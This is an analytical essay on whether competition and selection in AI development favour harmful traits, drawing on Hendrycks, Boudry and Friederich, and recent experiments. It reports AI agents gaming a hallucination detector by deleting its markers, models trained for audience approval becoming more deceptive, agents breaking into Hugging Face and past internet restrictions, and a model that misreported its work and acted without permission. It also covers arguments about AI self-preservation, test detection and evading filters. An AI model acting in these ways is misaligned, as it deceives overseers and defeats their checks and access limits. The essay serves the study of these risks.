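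After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents had better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and they made several attempts at a problem before choosing one. Two control versions did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

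These gains extended beyond the test used for selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had not been selected on Polyglot. Its code also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with that code and 19% with the original agent's code. For coding ability, the fitness gradient therefore pointed roughly where the researchers wanted, and they found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents.

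In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that prevented the language model from "hallucinating" the use of tools. The model sometimes reported, for example, that all of its tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers placed markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, and a detector looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would mean that the model was imitating a tool. The top score was 2.

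Agent 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Agent 114 got a perfect 2 without solving it, after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format. The edit would have earned the same score whether the model was trying to cheat or just tidying up.

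Here the pressure was mildly adversarial, because disabling a check earned a higher score than actually reducing the fault. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, which helped but did not solve the problem. They report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the detector's code. They found the trick by reading the agent's code, which may be harder with a larger and more complicated system.

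Several later systems change what counts as fitness. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, judges agents partly by their descendants, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains. This addresses a mismatch that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement, since an agent can be good at coding but have descendants that improve little. Judging agents by their descendants is also closer to how biologists think about fitness over several generations.

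*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises the earlier systems for keeping a fixed scoring rule, which leaves them open to cheating and to the biases of automated judges. In the new system, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Agents and evaluators could then drift together towards a shared mistake, so a new evaluator has to pass a test against known correct answers before it replaces the old one. The method depends on having such answers, which are easier to get for computer programs than for marriage advice.

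An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes the code of its own child, so it comes closer to reproduction than GPT-4o did. It is still a breeder scenario, although most of the breeder's work is automated. The researchers wrote the program that picks the parents, runs the tests and keeps the archive, and the agents cannot change it. The researchers also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits.

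### Winning over an audience

Customers apply their own standards, and a seller who wants to succeed may train AI to meet them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when AI is trained to succeed with an audience. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: advertising products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about the news. The audience was 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini.

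For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages and the audience voted for one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winner and discarded the loser. In a second method, *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what audience members thought of both messages. They compared each trained model with its original version on new material and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other harmful content. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

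The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original model.

| Task and model | Gain in success (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
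| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose 188.6%. Llama's posts on the same task became more successful and more truthful. El and Zou also count populist rhetoric in the election task as a harm, and it rose for both models.

Some of the changes are very small. In Llama's sales pitches, the rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more deceptive messages out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, the number it found deceptive varied from 18 to 26. The paper's abstract also combines figures from different training runs. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, but its 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. The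 abstract's election figures come from two different models.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. The models again became more successful. On average across the models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. So the direction of the gradient depended on the audience as well as the task.

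They also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that success with the simulated audience carried over to humans, but it doesn't show that deception caused the success. The trained pitches may also have been livelier, and nobody has yet varied deception alone, as Andersson did with the length of widowbirds' tails. Real customers can also look things up, return a product or warn their friends, and El and Zou acknowledge that such knowledge might reduce the problem.

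The 2026 follow-ups appear to be related experiments, not direct replications. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts from a simulated client that could not verify their claims. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. When the researchers allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this revision, and the model lied more often.

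Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that rivals using a different strategy cannot displace it. Their experiment can't establish that, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population reproduced. The agents were also highly deceptive from the start, with falsehoods in at least 84% of single-round bidding sessions even when the instructions did not mention deception. More lying did not always help agents win. In one pairing, the win rate was 80% without explicit permission to deceive and 66% with it, although permission greatly increased the density of lies.

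Other researchers have changed the rules of the market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), simulated sellers with only their reputation at stake deceived buyers at similar rates whether the financial pressure came from platform fees, debt or a price war. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, brought deception close to zero under platform fees or debt, but the warrants lost most of their effect in a price war. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews a range of similar studies and finds that agents commonly behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge. It argues that researchers have given too little attention to incentives that a marketplace operator could change.

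All of these markets are simulations, and they leave out most of what happens when a company decides whether to renew a subscription. Some of the pressures in them also exist outside the laboratory. Pilgrim and colleagues note that tokens cost money or are limited in most real AI systems, which could favour short answers over accurate ones wherever customers can't or don't check the results. Their token market also shows how quickly a population can lose its variety under strong selection. In eight of ten runs, all twenty agents at the end descended from a single founder.

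El and Zou's models also did not reproduce. The audience chose between messages, and the researchers used gradient descent to change one model at a time. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents formed a reproducing population, but the experimenters' program copied them.

### Copying with no one choosing

If AI systems copied themselves or each other without permission, a variant's fitness would depend on whether it could avoid deletion and pay for or break into computers to run on. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can replicate themselves, but for this kind of evolution to occur, the copies would also have to persist, differ from one another and pass on the differences that helped them.

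Usefulness might still raise fitness in such an environment, since people would have reason to tolerate or pay for a helpful program. But a program that could get its own computing power would no longer need anyone's approval. A developer who disliked the result could not correct it by editing a reward signal, as OpenAI did, or by removing an agent from an archive.

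## Does competition between developers favour AIs that harm people?

In Hendrycks's account, people copy AI systems, at least at first, so his argument does not require the systems to escape and copy themselves. Rivalry between companies and between armies determines what people copy. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to keep AI safe.

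### How rivalry narrows people's choices

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a hypothetical story. Companies give AI agents small jobs, such as writing emails, and check the results. After months without a mistake, they stop checking to save money. Later they set the agents open-ended goals and give them access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors that delegate more. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a chief executive who goes through the same steps until the executive's role is "largely nominal".

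Some companies in the story also loosen their agents' *side-constraints*, the rules about how an agent may pursue its goal. One company's agent must never break the law, while another's only has to avoid getting caught breaking it. The looser rule gives an agent more options, some of them profitable, so agents with loose rules tend to outcompete the others.

Armies face the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines a war in which one side's leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they make them more autonomous, but expect certain defeat if only the enemy does so. Leaders who think defeat would end their country might accept the 10% risk, even if losing control could kill everyone.

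His evidence that competition already erodes safety is the history of AI since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and was more versatile but harder to understand. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not planned, some of them dangerous. The trend is real, but it doesn't show that competition favours opacity itself, because nobody has offered buyers an equally capable transparent system. Developers adopted deep learning because it worked much better, and it was also more opaque, so selection for capability increased opacity indirectly.

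Hendrycks sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection here. He reasons that if a company chooses an AI to avoid losing to a rival, competition determines the choice. But competing for hospital contracts can reward quite different traits from competing for clicks, so what customers want still matters.

### Deception, power and the off switch

Volkswagen once installed software that made its engines run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more on the road, so the US government unknowingly rewarded cars that only appeared clean. Hendrycks thinks AI agents could learn to detect tests too. A developer that deletes every agent it catches misbehaving will keep some that misbehave only when nobody is looking, and if hidden misbehaviour gives them an advantage, it will spread. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it,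 partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught.

Power-seeking could spread because an agent with more money, information and influence usually does its job better, which gives its owner a reason to keep it and other companies a reason to copy it. The agent might also use its influence to persuade people to keep using it.

Hendrycks illustrates self-preservation by comparing an AI that is easy to deactivate with one so deeply involved in a company's daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive, even if it has no wish to. *The Darwinian Argument* extends the point to power grids and the internet, where disabling an AI might be too disruptive for people to accept.

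A system's fitness depends on how many customers adopt it as well as how long they keep it. Suppose 300 firms a year adopt an assistant that they can drop at any time, and they keep it for two years on average. A second assistant is so hard to remove that firms keep it for six years, but this deters buyers, and only 100 firms a year install it. In the long run, about 600 firms will be using each. AI companies, like sellers of accounting software, would like their products to be hard to replace, but buyers have good reason to resist.

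Hendrycks himself warns that power-seeking and self-preservation are not the same as selfishness in the evolutionary sense, and can reduce fitness. For example, an agent that hoards resources may lose to one that uses them to create allies.

### Why kindness to humans might not evolve

Natural selection has also produced a lot of altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such altruism and argues that they would not lead AIs to be altruistic toward humans.

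*Kin selection* favours helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. By Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the helper's cost in offspring, b is the relative's gain, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Giving up one offspring therefore pays if it brings a sibling more than two. Between an AI and a human, r is close to zero, so hardly any benefit to the human would be large enough. (Hendrycks's paper states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Copies of the same AI have an r close to 1, so selection could lead them to make large sacrifices for one another.

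*Reciprocity* favours helping those who will help in return, or whose gratitude improves the helper's reputation. Hendrycks accepts that it could protect people for as long as they have something to offer. After that, he expects AIs to cooperate with people about as rarely as people cooperate with ravens. But people, unlike ravens, own data centres and, in Lo and Zhao's model, restore AIs after a failure.

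*Group selection* favours groups whose members cooperate. Hendrycks argues that a group of AIs would do better without human members who slow it down, and that competition between groups makes them hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees. AIs might be unusually good at forming cooperative groups, since they could inspect one another's code for signs of cheating, but this would help people only if the AIs cooperated with them too.

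Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent AIs would become more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure, for instance, might decide to replace humans with something that feels more pleasure per unit of energy. Someone who gave each condition an independent 80% chance of holding would have only about 51% confidence in all three.

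These arguments are reasons to think selection might not create kindness towards humans, but they don't establish how quickly it would remove kindness that developers had already trained into a system. Evolved dispositions often extend beyond the cases where they were useful. For example, many people care about animals that can never repay them. Kindness that only slightly reduces an AI's competitiveness could last a long time, especially if people prefer to copy kind systems.

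### From selfish behaviour to selfish motives

Hendrycks infers selfish motives from selfish behaviour, but this inference fails if unselfish motives can help an AI spread. Parents usually care about their children for the children's own sake, yet this care also spreads the parents' genes. If people copy AIs that care about them, that care could also spread the AIs' design.

One reply is that behaviour can do harm without any motive. In *The Darwinian Argument*, Hendrycks counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless. This avoids confusing the two meanings of "selfish", but the same definition would cover a power loom. It also makes the conclusion less alarming, because a loom can't plan how to stop people from regulating it or switching it off. Hendrycks's own account of catastrophe relies partly on AIs that anticipate people's countermeasures, and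 he writes that the problem becomes "especially hazardous" if AIs intend to act selfishly.

A better reply is that side-constraints put caring AIs at a disadvantage. An AI that only pretends to care can do everything a caring AI would do, and can also exploit people when it is safe to do so, so pretenders should outcompete sincere AIs. But a pretender has to know when people are watching and keep up the act until they stop, and developers might detect and delete selfish systems before any of them becomes that skilled. Pretending may also take more effort, since a sincere AI doesn't have to keep calculating whether it will get caught. Caring AIs also need not follow rules naively, and could break one to protect people from a selfish rival. The reply therefore depends on whether AIs learn to conceal selfish motives before developers remove those motives.

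### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion through a series of verbal arguments. Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who he said put the probability of doom at over 80%, had not built a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics have so many. He suggested two assumptions to include in one.

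Humans will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. People preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most people don't look for ruthless assistants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of Hendrycks's argument, uses examples from nature that include chimpanzees that attack other groups and lions that kill cubs, but these animals didn't have to please customers to reproduce.

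Cowen's second assumption is that humans can use *principal-agent contracts*, which pay a worker (the agent) for results when the employer (the principal) can't fully observe the worker's effort. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the right contract can in theory produce the best possible outcome. If the worker dislikes risk, they will shirk somewhat but usually still do a fair amount of work. Cowen adds that people might stop investing in AIs that shirked completely, which would select against shirking. But these contracts need results that the employer can measure, and an AI that can fake those results could satisfy the contract without doing the work.

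An AI can also please people without benefiting them, as OpenAI found with its flattering version of GPT-4o. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than selfish or dominant. On this view, people need not fear that AI will want to enslave them, but an AI might confirm their unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. The fitness gradient could then harm people even though Cowen is right about who does the selecting.

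In Price equation terms, Cowen expects the covariance between fitness and human utility to start out positive. Hendrycks expects it to turn negative once AIs can appear useful in ways that people can't check. These views are compatible, and only a model with realistic numbers could show whether and when the sign would change. Lo and Zhao's model, in which people do some of the selecting, partly meets Cowen's request.

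### Who pays for cheating?

Customers, courts and regulators could make dishonesty unprofitable. Suppose an AI agent can earn its company $10,000 by deceiving a client, and a court would make the company pay $300,000 if the deception were discovered. If one deception in 20 is discovered, the expected penalty is $15,000 and honest agents do better. If only one in 50 is discovered, the expected penalty is $6,000 and deceptive agents do better. An agent that could tell which deceptions were unlikely to be discovered would do better still. Hendrycks similarly argues that most businesses obey the law, but that one that steals trade secrets when the theft is lucrative and hard to detect will probably beat its more principled rivals.

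Customers can punish developers only for faults they notice. A programmer soon finds out if an AI's code doesn't run, but a patient may never learn that medical advice was slightly wrong. The user may also not be the one paying for the system. Hendrycks gives the example of social media, where platforms refine the algorithms that hook users and discontinue those that don't. Advertisers pay the platforms for this attention, even though much of the harm falls on users.

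Both sides can cite aviation regulation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft design before it enters service, and Hendrycks cites a 95% fall in deaths from commercial aviation over 20 years. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* treats the industry as a warning, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after two had crashed. Hendrycks accepts that aviation rules often follow disasters and wants rules for AI to come first.

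The penalty for skipping precautions in AI has sometimes been small. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with documentation that did not mention safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that the company might have run tests without publishing them, and that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But DeepSeek released the model's weights, so it cannot recall the model if someone discovers a problem. Transformer also says that such releases strengthen the case for US companies to cut corners on safety.

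### Competition and caution in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to what Hendrycks predicted, because the promise to pause lapses when rivals catch up, which is when competition is strongest.

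In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They disagreed about what to do, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

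Yet some companies did slow down alone. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI for this had few alternatives, because KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Selection cannot favour the safer company if they all have similar lapses.

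In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions, and then shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The second decision is more relevant to Hendrycks's argument because it was a choice about an AI's traits. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI selected against two of the traits Hendrycks expects to spread, at a time when thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge.

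OpenAI may have made the decision as much for commercial reasons as out of caution. Sam Altman, its chief executive, treated it as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. That supports Cowen, who expected people to reject assistants of this kind. But OpenAI removed one variant and kept the base model because it hoped to train later models from it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. *OpenAI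 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving engineers from capability work to safety and security, although smaller-scale research continued.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date and Anthropic released new versions of its products in September and November. But Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false disclosure to investors carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

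Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is only weak evidence that investors reward caution, because a major share index added the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. WPXI also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in twelve.

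These events refute the claim that competition always defeats caution, but they fit the weaker claim that competition limits how cautious a company can be. The announced pauses lasted weeks, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had given up much of its lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. A company with a smaller lead might not have waited so long. The pauses also mainly delayed models, and a delayed model can have the same harmful traits unless the developer uses the time to remove them.

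### What the remedies would have to achieve

Hendrycks doesn't expect any one remedy to be sufficient, and proposes several in the hope that each will cover some of the others' gaps.

The first is to give AIs better intrinsic motivations. One of his suggestions is a *moral parliament*, in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories, in proportion to how plausible people find each theory, and follows the outcome of their negotiations. This should prevent a single value from crowding out the rest. In the Price equation, this training works through the copying term, so it would have to add more utility than selection removes. The new motives would also have to survive in AIs that can edit their own values, since Hendrycks expects AIs that value fitness above all else to spread fastest.

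Constraints on an AI's actions are meant to prevent harm even if its motives are bad. Hendrycks describes an *artificial conscience*, a separate module that examines an agent's planned actions and blocks the unacceptable ones. If a conscience makes an agent less competitive, developers will be tempted to remove it, so it must either have very little effect on competitiveness or be compulsory for everyone. Hendrycks also recommends tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings, but these must catch hidden faults too, or they will favour AIs that conceal them. Forcing an AI to be honest about its beliefs would not be enough, because it could sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

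Institutions could change the fitness gradient. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would restrain any AI trying to seize power, as groups of people have banded together against would-be tyrants. The coalition would have to make seizing power less advantageous than cooperating. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if its members turned on humans. Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to delete harmful systems.

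Regulation would need to make harmful traits a disadvantage for every serious competitor. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes a proposal by Amodei that resembles Hendrycks's call for an aviation-style regulator. Independent testers would examine the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. In November, Amodei added a call for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. Such tests would reduce the fitness of dangerous models only if they measured the danger well and kept up with new models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*.

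Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is for companies and nations to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures", which may go further than necessary. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Rivals could still compete over price and quality if none of them gained by neglecting safety. Even an agreement to ensure that could be legally risky. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

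A US law would settle that question for American companies, but it would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that no intervention should put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage. They recommend developing technology that would let governments verify an agreement even if they distrust each other.

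## Can people control AI selection as breeders do?

Hendrycks designed his remedies to counter a selection pressure towards selfishness. Boudry and Friederich doubt that ordinary AI development creates such a pressure. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He starts from Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, but his conclusion that selection tends to produce selfish creatures rests on examples of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

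Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI is domesticated by this test, since companies decide which models to develop, release and retire. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army that selects AI for lethality controls its reproduction as fully as a company does. Boudry and Friederich claim only that when people do the selecting, there is no general reason to expect systems that put their own survival first.

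### How Darwinian is AI development?

To compare AI with wolves, they borrow the idea of *Darwinian spaces* from a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places populations on several scales instead of simply asking whether they evolve by natural selection. In standard cases, there is plenty of variation, copying is reliable, the fitness landscape is fairly smooth, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

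Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the standard case in several respects.

| | Standard natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Largely engineers' changes, made with partial understanding |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From earlier versions, rivals' products and shared research |
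| Size of steps | Mostly small | Small adjustments and complete redesigns |
| What does the selecting | The natural environment | Developers, customers and regulators |

The factors in the first three rows affect how selection builds complicated traits, but they don't determine whether those traits are good for people. Mixed inheritance could even let a trait that evades human control spread faster than it would by descent alone. Bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by picking up genes from distant lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI might similarly find and incorporate code that helps it survive.

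Boudry and Friederich regard the last row as the most important. But people can control all the copying and still get traits they don't want, such as the inaccuracy that spread in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. Across all the agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high, 0.78, when the experimenters removed agents at random, so it came from the language model and not from the market. A breeder who had measured this correlation beforehand could have predicted the fall in accuracy. In an example from Boudry and Friederich, farmers had no such warning when breeding reactivated dormant genes in potatoes and made some varieties poisonous.

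### Dogs and farm foxes

Dogs show that selection can produce obedience, but nobody recorded how their domestication began. The best-known domestication experiment started in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms. His team tested how each fox reacted to people and let only the tamest breed, about one female in five and at most one male in 20.

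Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project, described the results in *American Scientist* in 1999. In the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, meaning they whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. That share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and 70–80% by the late 1990s. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive.

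Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which the team had not selected for. Many biologists took this as evidence that selection for tameness brings a set of other changes with it. Lord, Larson and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had already been breeding them for decades, so Belyaev did not start with wild animals. They also argued that some of the supposed by-products were older than the experiment. Their criticism weakens the case that selection for tameness produced these traits, but it affects the main result, that tameness responded to selection, much less.

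Breeders can make a population more docile in a few decades if they can measure docility. Belyaev's team could measure it in foxes, because a fox doesn't know what a test is for and is unlikely to fake its reaction to an outstretched hand. An AI system that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. Boudry and Friederich reply that, in a properly Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

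### Breeding for intelligence

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels gave a possible reason in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026). They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their breeder scenario closely matches Boudry and Friederich's domestication, and their ecosystem scenario matches going feral. Self-copying programs have already evolved without a human-set goal in closed digital worlds such as Tierra.

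Boudry answered in a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral", and made the same arguments at greater length in an online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He agrees that feral AI would be dangerous but denies that current methods are bringing it close. He points out, for example, that people chose the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had described as a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

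The deeper disagreement is about what people select AI for. Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which is largely what lets people control other animals. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that such selection will end up "closing the very gap that enables human control". Even the cleverest sheepdog is far less intelligent than its owner, so the history of breeding is no evidence of what happens when the gap closes.

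The breeder's equation can put rough numbers on this worry. Suppose developers select for capability with a gradient of 0.5. Capability and evasion (skill at getting around restrictions) both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Each generation, capability rises by 0.50 and evasion by 0.25, although nobody selected for evasion. To keep evasion constant, developers would have to select against it with a gradient of −0.25, which would reduce the gain in capability to 0.375, a quarter less. With a covariance of 0.8, the loss would be 64%. A company in a close race might not accept that. It would also need a reliable way to measure evasion before it could select against it.

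Boudry objects that people have bred chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and skill at chess doesn't help it get out of a computer. When an AI agent writes and runs software and handles passwords, the skills that make it useful overlap with those needed to break into or out of a system. One reader of Boudry's next essay on the subject cited the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that agents can get past restrictions without any history of blind selection for selfishness. It doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive, and they didn't start a lineage.

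Boudry's argument is stronger on motives. A more intelligent system has more ways to escape control, but it won't necessarily want to. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't require such a drive, since a system could evade a restriction simply because the restriction interferes with its task.

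Intelligence also makes AI systems harder for a breeder to inspect. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their behaviour, and will miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts this risk but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years before anyone understood genes.

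But a hidden fault in an AI system can do harm on a larger scale than a hidden bad temper in a dog, which can bite only the people near it. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Copies of the system that together perform a million tasks a day would then fail about ten times a day.

### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance seems to assume that responsible developers control copying. According to Müller and colleagues, this is less true when a company releases a model's weights openly. Users, hobbyists and competitors can then copy and modify the model cheaply, and each selects for something different. A company might select for docility, while a social media platform later selects for engagement and criminals select for skill at hacking.

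Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Dog breeds and medieval crop varieties came from the often unconscious choices of thousands of people, without a central authority planning them. He thinks having many different breeders should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

He is probably right about convergence, but variety also increases the chance that somebody produces a dangerous line. If each of 1,000 groups independently had a 0.1% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one group would do so would be about 63%. The damage would then depend on whether that line could spread.

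Boudry argues that the harm from AI used by criminals or built to be addictive comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He compares such AI to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. This is a good reason not to call the systems selfish, but it doesn't make the selection less harmful.

Deception raises a similar problem. Müller and colleagues say that language models already show deceptive skill and hidden triggers that survive normal safety work. Boudry thinks the models mostly just appear deceptive, because they learned from human writing and continue a story about a rogue AI as they would a romance novel. He also thinks deception lowers a model's fitness, because developers retrain models that behave deceptively. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of the deception matters little, because even deception learned in training could give an AI leverage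 over people and eventually help it replicate.

Boudry adds that a deployed language model gains no evolutionary advantage from deceiving anyone, since its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. But an AI agent's copying can depend on it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agent 114 got a perfect score by disabling a detector, and agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents of new agents.

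### A filter that breeds what it misses

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the *PNAS* paper, compares human control of AI to antibiotics. An antibiotic kills most bacteria, but the resistant ones survive and their descendants take over.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a population of AI systems contains 99 of type A and one of type B. A safety filter removes 90% of type A but only 10% of type B, which is better at passing tests. Developers then copy the survivors in proportion to their numbers to restore the population to 100, and apply the same filter again.

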